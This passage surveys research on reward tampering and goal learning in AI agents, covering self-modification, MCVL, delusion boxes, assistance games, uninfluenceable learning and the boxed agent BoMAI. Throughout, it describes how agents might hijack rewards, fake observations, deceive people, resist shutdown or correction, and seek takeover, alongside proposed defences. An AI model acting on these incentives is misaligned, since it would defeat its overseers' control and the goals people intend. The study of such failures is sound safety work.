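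*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) compares three agents that can rewrite themselves at any time. Its example is a chess program that receives between 0 and 1 per move through a text interface. Because of a bug, the interface also accepts a command that replaces the program's utility function with one that always returns 1.

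A hedonistic agent scores each future step with the function it will have at that step. If it discounts each later step by a factor γ, entering the command gives it a total score of 1/(1 − γ), or 10 if γ is 0.9. No way of playing chess could give it a higher total, so entering the command is optimal. In the worst case, the agent's only remaining goal is then to survive and keep receiving its constant score.

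Ignorant and realistic agents both judge futures by their current reward function. An ignorant agent assumes that its current policy will keep choosing its actions, so it sees no difference between rewriting itself and leaving itself alone, and it may damage itself by accident. A realistic agent predicts what its rewritten self would do. It foresees that a program satisfied with every position would play chess badly, so it doesn't enter the command that would rewrite it. The two agents correspond to the TI-ignoring and TI-considering variants, respectively.

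The main theorem is that if the realistic agent's first policy is optimal by the original utility function, every policy it later adopts also chooses optimal actions in the situations it actually reaches. At each step of the proof, suppose the agent considers a successor that would act worse after some observation. The agent gives every observation a positive probability, so adopting this successor has a lower expected value than keeping the present policy, and an optimal agent won't adopt it. Unlike Hibbard's result, the theorem does not require the agent to leave itself unchanged when a change makes no difference. However the agent breaks ties, it will make only harmless changes.

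The theorem assumes that the agent knows which of its actions modify it. It also covers only changes to the utility function, not changes to the chessboard program that supplies the function's input. Current-RF optimization has the same gap. The realistic agent also resists correction of a badly chosen utility function, and if its designers make it explore at random, it may remove the exploration because exploring usually lowers expected utility.

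*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that an optimal reward maximizer, whatever it believes about the world, will take a "rewire" action whenever it can if the action fixes every future reward at a value above any it could earn without tampering. According to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the prospect of tampering later would already give such an agent reasons to protect itself and deceive people. A current-RF agent lacks this motive, but it may still resist being switched off, since it can't collect diamonds once it is off.

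### From planners to trained networks

In a first small experiment, Everitt and colleagues used a grid based on the puzzle game *Baba Is You*, in which the agent can change the rules by pushing words. The user wanted diamonds, but there were more rocks. A standard agent soon learned to push the word that determined the reward and then collected rocks. The current-RF agent used one network to estimate how many rocks it would bring to the goal area and another to estimate how many diamonds, and it maximized whichever number the current rule rewarded. It received less reward than the standard agent but did much better at collecting diamonds.

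That design depended on knowing in advance that only rocks and diamonds could matter. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, developed a more general method, MCVL. It targets reward hacking, which covers tampering as well as any other way of getting high reward while failing at the intended task. MCVL works with learners that store their experiences and train on them repeatedly, and it uses the agent's present values to decide which experiences to store:

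1. The researchers first train the agent on experiences that contain no hacking. From these it learns a reward model, which predicts the reward for an action in a given state, and a value function, which predicts total future reward.
2. The agent then acts in the full environment. If the reward it receives is close to the reward model's prediction, it stores the experience.
3. Otherwise, the program makes two copies of the agent and gives them equal amounts of further training, usually thousands of updates. Only one copy trains on the new experience.
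4. The program simulates both copies from the same starting states. It scores them by adding up the rewards that the present reward model predicts over n steps and using the present value function for everything after that.
5. If the copy that trained on the new experience scores at least as well as the other, the agent stores the experience. If not, the program discards it and restarts the environment.

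Opryshko and colleagues tested MCVL in four grid worlds and three simulated robot tasks, with ten runs of each. They compared it with the same learner without the check, a policy that stopped learning after the first stage, and an "Oracle" that learned from the true reward. The learner without the check hacked its reward. MCVL never had access to the true reward, but its final performance on the intended task was comparable to the Oracle's in all seven environments. The policy that stopped learning did much worse on the robot tasks, so the MCVL agent had kept improving at them after the first stage.

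The researchers also tried a simpler design that is closer to pure current-RF optimization. They froze the reward model after the first stage and let the agent learn from the model's predictions without any check on new experiences. The last column of the table shows how this agent did on the intended task.

| Environment | False source of reward | Frozen reward model, no check |
|---|---|---|
| Box Moving | A square pays 5, but using it moves the box the wrong way | Matched the Oracle |
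| Absent Supervisor | A forbidden shortcut carries no penalty when the supervisor is away | Fell far below the Oracle |
| Tomato Watering | A bucket makes every square look like a watered tomato | Performance dropped |
| Rocks and Diamonds | A switch changes the reward for rocks from −1 to 10 | Matched the Oracle |
| Reacher (robot arm) | Holding a hidden button for 15 frames pays 50 | Matched the Oracle |
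| Ant (walking robot) | Hard impacts at speed trigger a faulty sensor | Matched the Oracle on average |
| HalfCheetah (running robot) | Running fast with the front low triggers a faulty sensor | Matched the Oracle |

A fixed reward function was therefore enough in five of the seven environments. This supports the basic idea of current-RF optimization, but most of these tests provide little evidence on whether MCVL's more elaborate check helps. The clearest evidence that it does comes from Absent Supervisor, where nine of the ten runs with a frozen model ended below the Oracle's worst run. In Tomato Watering, MCVL worked only because the researchers gave it a simulator that kept track of the real tomatoes, so the comparison there isn't fair.

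The check needs the long forecast in step 3 because the agent has to judge a change using its current reward model before that model begins to shift. When the researchers instead compared the agent before and after a single update, the check did not reliably prevent hacking. The policy changed only after the value function had begun to score the new behavior higher, and by then the reward model also scored it higher.

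Opryshko and colleagues also examined a common alternative, which penalizes a policy for departing from a trusted one. For each grid world, they checked whether any penalty strength would make the Oracle's policy score higher than both the trusted policy and the hacking policy. No strength worked in any run of Rocks and Diamonds. In the other grid worlds, the results depended on how they measured the departure and how they turned the learned values into policies.

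MCVL made training on the robot tasks 1.8 to 4.2 times slower. It also became less reliable when the full environment differed more from the one used in the first stage. Raising the number of supervisors on the screen from one to ten, a purely visual change, was enough to make it less reliable.

A more basic problem for a very capable agent is that MCVL examines an experience only after the agent has had it. The agent can therefore tamper once before MCVL stops it from learning to do so again and restarts the environment. This works in a simulation, but nobody could restart the world after an agent had taken permanent control of its reward.

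### A function for imagined futures

To use current-RF optimization, an agent must be able to apply its reward function to states it has only imagined. Everitt and colleagues call this query access. It is easy to provide if the reward function is a computer program and the agent represents the world in a form the program can read. Query access may even speed up learning, since the agent only has to learn how the world works and not what brings reward. But if reward comes from a person pressing a button, the agent has no program to query.

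An agent could learn to predict the button presses and plan with its predictions. Many agents that plan with learned models do something like this, and they can look similar to current-RF optimizers. They behave differently once they have tampered by accident. If such an agent walks over the rock parameter a few times, an accurate model of its rewards will come to predict that flipping the parameter increases reward, and the agent will plan to flip it. This is Cohen's original argument, in which the agent learns where its reward comes from by observing the signal. To avoid this, the function the agent uses to judge futures has to stay the same whatever rewards arrive later, or change only through a process such as MCVL's check.

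Everitt and colleagues distinguish tampering with a reward function from gaming it, which means exploiting a mistake in the existing function. Current-RF optimization gives no protection against gaming, because a function that stays the same keeps its errors. Opryshko and colleagues mention the boat-racing game *CoastRunners*, in which an agent learned to collect boosts repeatedly instead of following the track. If the reward model had already learned to reward boosts, MCVL would accept this behavior.

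They also calculated how errors limit MCVL's guarantee. Let ε_R be the largest error the reward model makes in any state and ε_Q the largest error of the value function. If the simulation is exact, MCVL is certain to reject an experience whenever learning from it would lower the true total reward by more than

2 × [ε_R × (1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ) + ε_Q × γⁿ]

In most of the grid worlds, γ was 0.95, n was 30, and rewards lay between −1 and 1. Suppose the error is 0.01 for the reward model and 0.2 for the value function. The threshold is then about 0.4. If the reward model is wrong by 0.5 in even one state, the threshold rises to about 16, while the true total can never exceed 20. The formula is conservative, because errors shared by both copies partly cancel out. But ε_R covers every state, including those the agent has never visited, and states in which it has tampered with something are likely to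 be unvisited.

A stronger optimizer is also better at finding such errors. In one run of the Ant task with a frozen reward model, the policy found behavior for which the model predicted far more reward than any policy could actually earn, and the policy's real performance collapsed.

An agent that rewrites its own learning process can also destroy the conditions it needs to learn, even if it judges each change by its present goal. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) examines when changes that seem rational on limited evidence have this effect. The agent may give itself so wide a range of possible predictors that its data can no longer show which ones will work on new cases. Learning remains guaranteed only if the range of predictors it can reach by modifying itself stays limited.

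## Agents with a known goal, and agents that infer the goal from people

Current-RF optimization leaves an agent with an incentive to tamper with the input to its reward function, for example by covering its camera. This incentive might disappear if the agent didn't need to learn its goal from a signal.

In the Hear This Idea interview, Cohen suggests that "optimal control" may be a better name than "reinforcement learning" for game-playing programs such as AlphaGo and AlphaZero, because their programmers gave them the rules of the game. Those rules specify what each move does and what counts as a win, so the program only has to find good moves. It has no hypotheses to test about the source of reward, so Cohen's argument about interfering with reward doesn't apply to it.

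The argument probably also wouldn't apply to a chess agent that had to learn from rewards, because its proximal model has to describe a whole planet with a computer on it. Suppose this takes 100 extra bits and a model's prior weight halves with each extra bit, as it does for AIXI. The proximal model then starts with about 10⁻³⁰ of the distal model's weight. In the earlier example with the sheet of paper, a weight of one in a thousand made the test worthwhile after 1,500 steps, but at this weight the test would become worthwhile only after about 2 × 10³⁰ steps. The agent would also struggle to run a test because it can only move pieces, and Cohen finds it hard to imagine which pawn moves would send a message to the people watching.

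Nobody can give an agent a program that computes the effects of all its actions in the real world, and nobody knows how to write the goal either. Programmers could type "make the world better", but they would still need a procedure that turns the sentence into a choice of actions. Cohen doesn't think this is impossible, but he has seen no convincing proposal.

### The delusion box

Even a goal written into the program can fail if it refers to what the agent observes. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) imagined a "delusion box" that lets an agent rewrite its own observations. At each step, the agent sends an action to the outside world and a program to the box. The world produces an observation, the box runs the program on it, and the agent receives the result. At first the program leaves every observation unchanged. They considered four idealized agents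 modeled on AIXI, and assumed that each had explored enough to be confident that the box existed.

| Agent | What it maximizes | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward it observes | Yes, to set the reward to 1 |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal early, where its observations determine success | Yes, to produce the shortest series of observations that counts as success |
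| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Yes, to make its observations predictable |
| Knowledge-seeking | What it will know about its environment at a later time | Not constantly, because the box would hide the world from it |

Let p be the probability the reward-seeking agent gives to the box existing, and r the average reward it expects without using the box. Using the box earns at least p per step. Not using it earns at most p × r + (1 − p), even if the agent would receive full reward in a world without a box. Using the box is therefore better once p exceeds 1/(2 − r). If r is 0.6, the agent will start using the box by the time it is about 71% sure that the box exists.

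The goal-seeking agent receives no reward signal and has its goal written into its program, but it still uses the delusion box to fake its observations. Each step of delay halves the value it places on success. If it needs ten steps to reach the goal in the world and two to fake the observations, the box is worth trying when its chance of working is above 1 in 256. Ring and Orseau note that the Gödel machine's design would not prevent this, because the agent can give its utility function false observations without changing the function.

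The knowledge-seeking agent gains most from observations it did not expect, and it can't learn much about the world from a program it wrote itself. Ring and Orseau argue this informally for a version that can foresee the results of its actions, and they expect a version that has to learn those results to behave similarly. The design shows that an agent can have a reason not to distort its own observations, but this agent seeks only information, so it has no reason to do what people want.

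In a second set of thought experiments, the environment could also overwrite the agents' code. Ring and Orseau argue that, in a simplified case, the reward-seeking agent then has the same best policy as an agent whose only goal is to keep its code intact. The box already supplies maximum reward, so the agent can lose reward only by losing the code that operates the box. Before using the box, the goal-seeking agent might look for safety by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats. Cohen's argument also goes from a faked signal to a contest over resources.

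### Scoring the inferred state of the world

Everitt and colleagues call this problem RF-input tampering: the agent leaves the reward function intact but influences the information it receives about the world. A remedy is to score the state of the world that the agent infers, instead of the observation. Bill Hibbard's version is the model-based utility function. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, argues that it avoids self-delusion. Everitt and colleagues' version is the belief-based reward. In both cases the basic idea is to score a history h as

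Σ P(s | h) × u(s)

where the sum runs over possible states s of the world, P(s | h) is the agent's belief that the world is in state s, and u(s) is the value of that state.

The history includes the agent's own actions, so in the magic-box example, an agent that holds up a piece of paper with a 1 on it knows that it did so. It infers that the box still shows 0.6 and scores the result as 0.6, so improving the world is the better plan.

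An agent that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule can't expect to raise its score by fooling itself. Suppose it gives a plan a 30% chance of success and scores success as 1 and failure as 0. If it keeps the camera clear, it has a 30% chance of later being sure the plan worked and a 70% chance of being sure it failed. If it covers the camera, it will still believe the chance is 30%. Its expected score is 0.3 either way.

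This holds only if the agent remembers covering the camera. If it could also erase the memory, it might later be certain of success. The agent therefore has to judge such a plan using its current way of forming beliefs, much as a current-RF agent judges futures by its current reward function. Everitt and colleagues conclude that combining these two kinds of design principles can remove the incentive to tamper with either the reward function or its input.

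The inferred state can also be wrong. Suppose the agent's model predicts that a plan will raise the number on the box to 0.95, but the plan would actually lower it to 0.3. The agent will prefer this plan to one that would reach 0.8. With a clear camera, it will discover the mistake, but perhaps too late to undo the damage. A more capable agent may have a better model, but it also searches through more plans, so it has more chances to find one that its model overrates.

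The hardest part may be specifying which state the function should score. If the agent learned its own model, the designers have to find the part of it that represents the number on the box. They might look for a part that has always matched the displayed digits, but the part that represents the camera image would also have matched them, so the designers would face the same ambiguity as between the distal and proximal models. If they chose the wrong part, the agent would cover the camera even though its model still correctly represented the number on the box.

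Hibbard expects this task to become harder as models improve. A self-driving car's model contains streets, traffic signals and cyclists, so engineers can specify that the car should wait for a cyclist before it turns. But he also imagines a company whose AI talks with everyone through electronic companions and learns a model of the whole society. Nobody could understand that model well enough to design such detailed safeguards. Hibbard also argues that people can't adequately describe their values in rules, so an AI should learn them statistically.

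An AI that scored outcomes by people's values might change the people to make them easier to satisfy. To prevent this, Hibbard proposes a function that scores the world at one time by the values people hold at another. For example, it could score next year's world by this year's values, so changing people's values in the meantime would not raise the score.

### When the agent's concepts change

Even a goal that the designers have attached to the right part of an agent's model can lose its meaning when the agent adopts a better model. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis. An agent's ontology is the set of states and objects in its model. In his example, an agent must keep a region at a certain temperature, which its programmers defined by the movement of atoms. The agent then replaces classical physics with quantum physics,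 in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, and its new model may not mention them.

A goal defined by observations avoids this crisis, because the set of possible observations stays the same when the model changes. But de Blanc rejects it because a reward signal is only a proxy for the changes people want, and an agent may manipulate it. Designers therefore face a trade-off between a goal based on signals the agent can manipulate and one whose meaning may change as the agent learns.

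De Blanc proposes translating the goal from the old model to the new one. His method looks for a map that gives each state in the new model a probability distribution over states in the old one, and a second map in the other direction. A good pair of maps lets either model simulate the other, so translating a state, predicting the result of an action and translating back should give nearly the same answer as predicting the result directly. The two models should also predict similar observations. The method minimizes the total mismatch using KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. The value of a new state is then the average value of the old states it maps to.

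He tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places and wants to stand at the right end. It can see when it is at either end but cannot tell the middle places apart. It then discovers that the corridor has five places. In the best of ten runs, the method matched the two ends correctly and divided the new middle place almost evenly between the two old inner places. The agent's goal was still to stand at the right end.

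The ends were easy to match because the agent could see them. A goal of standing in the third place from the left would have been harder to match, because that place was also next to the right end in the old corridor, but these are different places in the new one. De Blanc's map gives a value of 1 to the place next to the right end and about 0.5 to the third from the left. The old model didn't show which description the designers had meant, so the method had to rely on the structure of the corridor.

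De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* suggests defining states by the observable consequences of the agent's interaction with the world, rather than by their labels in a particular model. Such a definition could still apply if the labels changed, but the designers would still have to specify which consequences matter to them.

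### Inferring the goal from what people do

Designers who can't write down what people want could have the agent work it out. In inverse reinforcement learning, the agent observes human behavior, assumes that it serves some goal, infers the goal and then pursues it. Unlike a program that only copies behavior, the agent may pursue the goal by means that no person would have used. The inference uses Bayes' rule:

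P(goal | actions) ∝ P(goal) × P(actions | goal)

The last factor, the likelihood, is a model of how people with a given goal would behave. A common choice is Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of an action increases exponentially with how well it serves the goal, but people can still make mistakes.

In an assistance game, a human and an assistant act in the same environment and share one reward function. As *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) explains, only the human knows the goal at the start. The human can therefore act partly to teach the assistant, and what the assistant should conclude from an action depends on the human's whole policy. If the assistant saw actions that none of its hypotheses explained, it would typically lose confidence and do nothing.

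For a long time, these games were too hard to solve at a realistic scale. Earlier work used about ten possible goals or fewer, according to *AssistanceZero* (2025). That paper describes an assistant for the building game *Minecraft*, in a setting with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. *AssistanceZero* uses a neural network to predict the human's actions and the rewards, and plans with these predictions. It did better than imitation learning and model-free reinforcement learning, and it significantly reduced the number of actions human players had to take.

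Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, studied a game repeated T times, in which the human sees the state of the world and the assistant sees only the human's actions. Their algorithms guarantee about 63% (1 − 1/e) of the utility of the best pair of policies in hindsight, minus a shortfall that grows roughly as T^(3/4), so the shortfall per round shrinks toward zero as T grows. They also proved that guaranteeing a larger fraction is computationally intractable.

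In the formal game, the assistant observes the human's actions directly. A real machine receives only a record of them, and Cohen argues in the interview that this brings back the original ambiguity. On the distal model, people chose their actions to bring about good outcomes. Those actions also reliably led a machine to record human-like actions, and on the proximal model this was their purpose. An agent that adopted the proximal model would take control of the machine to ensure that human-like actions kept being entered. Cohen thinks the agent would again have an incentive to test the two models, although the test would look somewhat different.

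He adds that the agent may be more likely to dismiss the proximal model from the start than in the magic-box case. One possible reason is that the distal model predicts human actions better. Suppose a person in a kitchen has ten possible actions, and someone who wants tea would boil water 90% of the time. If the person only wanted the machine to record something human-like, any of the ten would do, so the probability of boiling water would be 10%. Each observation of this kind multiplies the odds in favor of the distal model by nine, so twenty multiply them by about 10¹⁹. The proximal model could match these predictions by specifying that the record must look like the behavior of someone pursuing good outcomes, but it would then have to describe both those outcomes and the machine, which makes it more complex.

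This advantage may be smaller in an assistance game. People who demonstrate a task to a machine act partly so that the machine will record what they do. The proximal model is therefore partly true of them, and an agent would have more reason to take it seriously.

Designers could also rule out the proximal model by writing a likelihood in which people's actions are evidence only of the outcomes they want. Everitt and colleagues call this type of agent a direct learner. It maximizes the reward function people intend, which it can't change, and treats what they do and say as evidence about that function. In the grid with rocks and diamonds, a direct learner that trusts the user's corrections goes to the user at once and then collects diamonds. It has no reason to use a source it knows is untrustworthy.

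The agent never observes the intended reward, so it can't check the likelihood against data, and the designers have to get it right. A likelihood that assumes roughly rational users does not describe data that the agent has tampered with. If the likelihood is wrong, the agent may also dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative. A direct learner has no incentive to falsify the evidence, but it may want more of it. Everitt and colleagues mention that it might forcefully interrogate the user.

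### Learning that the agent cannot steer

In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020), Armstrong, Leike and colleagues worked out when an agent can manipulate what it learns about its own goal. In their example, a child will become a banker or a doctor, depending on which career the first parent it asks recommends. The child gets a reward of 10 for becoming a banker if that is its goal, and a reward of 1 for becoming a doctor if that is its goal.

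A learning process is uninfluenceable if the goal depends only on facts about the environment, so that the agent's actions can reveal it but not change it. Formally, there must be fixed probabilities P(R | μ) of each reward function R in each environment μ, such that after any complete history h

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h)

A process is unriggable if the reward function the agent expects to learn, averaged over the possible outcomes, is the same whatever policy it follows. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the reverse does not always hold.

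Whether the child can manipulate the process depends on what it believes about its parents. If it knows that they agree on a career but doesn't know which one, the process is uninfluenceable, because asking either parent reveals the same fact. If it knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor", the process is riggable, because the child can choose its goal by choosing whom to ask. It would ask its mother even if doing so lost it a point under either goal, because 9 points is still more than 1.

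If all four combinations of answers are equally likely, each parent has a 50% chance of saying "banker", so the process is unriggable. But it is still influenceable, because when the parents disagree, the goal depends on which parent the child asks. In a chess example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, the agent can swap the goals so that it will want its opponent to win. White and black are still equally likely to be the side it wants to win, so the process is unriggable. Yet the agent will make the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

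Armstrong and colleagues tested a version of the career problem in a small grid, where each step carried a penalty of 0.1. They counted the mother's answer as correct and compared an ordinary learner with a counterfactual learner, whose goal was whatever the mother would have said if asked.

| What the learner knows | What the ordinary learner does | Its true reward | Counterfactual learner's reward |
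|---|---|---|---|
| The mother will say "banker", the father "doctor" | Walks to the mother to hear the answer it already knows, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say "doctor" | Asks neither and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations are equally likely | Asks the father, who is nearer | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the second case, the ordinary learner knows what answer it would get if it asked. But if it doesn't ask, it still gives each goal a probability of one half, so it values the money at 5. Asking would lower that value to zero.

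The counterfactual method can make any learning process uninfluenceable. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate it with an agent that must maximize whatever reward function is in an envelope. If someone will write the function in an hour, the agent can write it first. If the agent must instead maximize the function someone would have written had the agent never been switched on, writing its own function achieves nothing. Everitt and colleagues point out that such an agent can learn to estimate the counterfactual function, provided that people choose a reward function by the same process in the real and imagined cases. However, the agent may ignore a real correction that people would not have made in the imagined case.

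Armstrong and colleagues concede that if people can modify a learning process while it runs, it is almost certainly riggable. The designers therefore must decide many things in advance, including what counts as a parent and what counts as asking. An uninfluenceable process also doesn't guarantee that the agent learns the right goal. The agent could learn to value what a machine would have recorded without interference, because that is also a fact about the environment.

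### Means mistaken for ends

An agent can also misread evidence that nobody has tampered with. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. A helpful assistant would cook more vegetables in the first case and look for healthier ice cream in the second.

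Marklund and colleagues credit earlier work by Marklund and Van Roy with showing that common methods fail to separate what people want for its own sake from what they want as a means. With these methods, researchers often ask people to choose between two short clips of behavior and assume that they prefer the clip with more reward in it. But people also consider what they expect to happen afterward. Suppose two clips contain equal reward, but one ends in a situation from which Alice expects five more points. If her choices follow the usual logistic formula, she picks that clip 99% of the time, and the method assigns five extra points of reward to the situation itself. Marklund and colleagues proved that the learned reward is the expected future value plus a constant if people choose in this way between single steps from the same starting point, the comparisons link all the states, and there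 is enough data.

The main example shows how much damage this can do. An agent starts in a common state with a reward of 0, where it usually has to wait a long time. It then passes through an intermediate state with a reward of −1 to a final state with a large reward, and returns to the start. For illustration, suppose the final reward is 1,000 and a round takes 100 steps on average, so completing rounds earns about 10 points per step. If the learned function wrongly gives the intermediate state 50 points, completing rounds appears to earn 10.5 points per step, while staying in the intermediate state appears to earn 50. The agent therefore stays there and actually earns −1 per step, the worst possible average.

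The researchers proved that in this example even a slight mixture of reward and future value is enough, if the final reward is large and the wait is long. They have not extended the theorem to more complex environments, and they expect that real learned rewards will rarely fit their exact definition of such a mixture. But something similar has already happened in the game *Montezuma's Revenge*. An agent had to climb a ladder on the way to a key, and its learned reward function gave it reward for reaching the top. It stayed on the top rung indefinitely and never finished the level.

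Marklund and colleagues describe how the same mistake could make a system avoid being switched off. If people want the system to shut down, and it has learned to value the steps that lead to shutdown, it could collect reward for those steps repeatedly, but only as long as it did not complete the shutdown.

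## Boxed agents whose goal ends with the episode

An agent that learns its goal from a reward signal can lack a motive to seize the signal if nothing it does in the outside world can affect the rewards it counts. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) designed such an agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*. BoMAI works in episodes and maximizes only the reward of the current one. It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, and the episode ends before the operator can leave.

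### The sealed room

At each step of an episode, BoMAI displays text on a screen. The operator reads it, types a reply and enters a reward between 0 and 1. To leave, the operator presses a button. The computer then ends the episode by recording a reward of 0 for every remaining step, and only after that does the door open. A time limit ensures that every episode ends. The next episode begins only when an operator starts it, which locks the door again.

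Suppose an episode has ten steps and BoMAI expects a reward of 0.6 at each. After four steps, it sees how to persuade the operator to leave the room and build a machine that would set its rewards to 1 for the next thousand years. An agent with a long horizon would do this. But the episode ends when the operator leaves, so BoMAI would finish with 2.4 points instead of 6. Its goal doesn't include rewards from later episodes, so it keeps the operator in the room.

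In a causal influence diagram of this setup, no path runs from an episode's actions through the outside world to the same episode's rewards. Cohen and colleagues argue that even an omniscient BoMAI that knew how to take over the world would gain nothing by doing so. BoMAI may still have an incentive to influence things inside the room, including the operator.

The operator is there to judge the agent's work, not to act as a guard. Some work, such as a research proposal, needs a human judge because nobody knows how to write a program to evaluate it. For simpler tasks, an automatic scorer could replace the operator.

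### Planning and asking for help

At the start of each episode, BoMAI picks the world-model with the highest posterior weight and follows the policy with the highest expected total reward for the episode under that model. If three models have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, it plans as if the first were certainly true, whereas AIXI would average over all three. One advantage of using a single model, which Cohen (2019) mentions in the forum thread *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, is that several dangerous models with small weights can't combine to influence the plan.

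An agent that always trusted its favorite model might never discover that the model was wrong. BoMAI therefore hands some whole episodes to a human mentor, a different person from the operator, who chooses every action. The probability that it does so is

min(1, η × IG)

Here η is a positive constant set by the designers, and IG is the information BoMAI expects to gain from a mentor-led episode. BoMAI keeps weights for the mentor's possible policies as well as for world-models. If w is the present weight of a pair consisting of a world-model ν and a mentor policy π, and w′ is its weight after the episode, then

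IG = E[ Σ w′(ν, π) × log( w′(ν, π) / w(ν, π) ) ]

The sum runs over all such pairs. It is the KL divergence of the new weights from the old ones, so it is large when BoMAI expects the episode to change its beliefs a lot.

For example, suppose BoMAI considers only two pairs, and a mentor-led episode would show for certain which is correct. If they are equally likely, the expected gain is about 0.69 nats. With η set to 0.5, BoMAI calls the mentor with a probability of about 35%. Once it is 99% sure of one pair, the expected gain drops to 0.056 nats and the probability to about 3%.

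In the forum thread, Cohen explains that a person has to do the exploring because an agent that chose its own experiments to gain as much information as possible would have to try killing everyone, to check whether that unexpectedly produced high reward. BoMAI decides only when to explore and leaves the choice of how to explore to a human mentor.

### Matching the mentor

The results on BoMAI's ability assume that the true environment is among its world-models and that the mentor's true policy is among the policies it considers. To make this plausible, the designers would have to include an enormous range of models, some of which simulate the whole world, and nobody could run such a program. Cohen and colleagues compare it to minimax, the idealized method of searching all the moves in a game, which came long before practical game-playing programs.

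Their first theorem is that the probability of calling the mentor fades away. Let p be this probability for a given episode. BoMAI expects to learn at least p × IG from the episode, because the mentor leads it with probability p. Since p is at most η × IG, the expected gain is at least p²/η. But BoMAI starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, the entropy of its prior, and can't expect to gain more information than that in total. The sum of p² over all episodes therefore has a finite expected value, which is at most

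η × (entropy of the prior) / (prior weight of the true environment × prior weight of the mentor's true policy)

A finite limit can still be very large. If the two prior weights multiply to 10⁻³⁰, the limit is 10³⁰ times η times the entropy. The theorem doesn't imply that BoMAI eventually stops calling on the mentor. If p were 1/i in episode i, the sum of p² would be only about 1.6, but the mentor would lead about 14 of the first million episodes on average and keep leading occasional episodes forever.

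The main theorem is that any shortfall in BoMAI's expected reward per episode, compared with the mentor's, eventually shrinks to zero. The proof first shows that BoMAI's favorite model becomes accurate at predicting what happens under both the mentor's policy and BoMAI's own. If its predictions about the mentor stayed wrong by some fixed amount, BoMAI would still have something to learn from mentor-led episodes, and p could not shrink to zero. BoMAI gets regular evidence about its own policy by following it.

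BoMAI always chooses the plan that its model rates highest, so it never picks one that the model rates below the mentor's. Suppose the model predicts a reward of 6.0 for the mentor and 6.5 for BoMAI's own plan, and each prediction is within 0.1 of the true value. Then BoMAI's plan earns at least 6.4 and the mentor earns at most 6.1.

Cohen and colleagues expect BoMAI to do far better than the mentor, though they did not prove this. If the operator supplied enough data on cancer, for example, BoMAI could propose groundbreaking research even if the mentor knew little about the subject. Once people were satisfied with its performance, they could dismiss the mentor and lose only the guarantee that BoMAI would keep improving.

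### Rewards stored in a memory cell

These theorems don't address safety, and the diagram of the sealed room doesn't establish it either. BoMAI has to learn its world-model, and Cohen and colleagues point out that it could learn a dangerous one. Someone could still alter the episode's rewards after the door opens, even though they seem fixed by then, because they are "set in silicon" in a memory cell of the computer.

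BoMAI could model its reward as whatever the operator enters or as whatever the memory cell ends up holding. Both models fit all the data if nobody has ever tampered with the cell. In the earlier example, BoMAI could talk the operator into leaving after four steps and starting a process that changes the episode's stored total to 10. The first model predicts a total of 2.4, but the second predicts 10. If BoMAI favored the second model, it would have a reason to act on the outside world after all. This is the same ambiguity as the one between the distal and proximal models of the magic box.

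A participant in the forum thread found another version of the problem. During episode 117, BoMAI might print something that later leads people to run many copies of that episode, most of them with high rewards, on the chance that its present run is one of the copies. Cohen replied that this plan also requires the operator to leave the room, so a defense against the memory-cell model should cover it too.

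### A prior that charges for memory

The defense is a prior that gives such models a low weight from the start. Each world-model is a Turing machine, a simple abstract computer that does its calculations on a tape divided into cells. These machines have two working tapes, a short one with ℓ cells and one of unlimited length. During an episode, the machine can't move along the unlimited tape, so it must compute rewards on the short one. Between episodes, it can use both tapes but can't output anything.

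This arrangement suits the true model because a sealed room has a limited number of possible states, so a limited memory is enough to predict what happens inside it. The true model can hold the outside world fixed during the episode and compute the changes afterward. Suppose BoMAI's words make the operator decide to phone a friend after leaving. The true model can compute the consequences of the call once the episode is over. The memory-cell model needs a longer short tape because it predicts that those consequences will affect the episode's rewards, and so has to compute them during the episode.

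The prior multiplies a model's weight by β, a number between 0 and 1, for each cell on the short tape. If β is 0.5, ten extra cells divide the weight by 1,024, and a model can't make up that difference unless it predicts better than models without the extra cells.

A machine can also store information in its internal states. Cohen and colleagues close this loophole in the 2021 version of the work, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, by counting each doubling of the number of states as one extra cell.

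The safety theorem depends on the Space Requirements Assumption. A world-model is benign if the reward it predicts corresponds to something in the real world that does not depend on any outside event caused by the episode's actions. The assumption is that every non-benign model that is accurate enough about what happens under BoMAI's actual policy needs more memory during an episode than the true model.

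Given this assumption, the Eventual Benignity theorem states that the probability of BoMAI using only benign models from some episode onward approaches 1 as β approaches 0. The proof combines three facts:

1. BoMAI's favorite model eventually becomes accurate about what happens under its policy.
2. If β is small enough, the favorite model will probably end up using no more memory than the true model. When the true model starts with 1,000 times the combined weight of all the models that need more memory, the chance that such models keep returning to the top forever is below one in 1,000.
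3. By the assumption, an accurate model that uses no more memory than the true one is benign.

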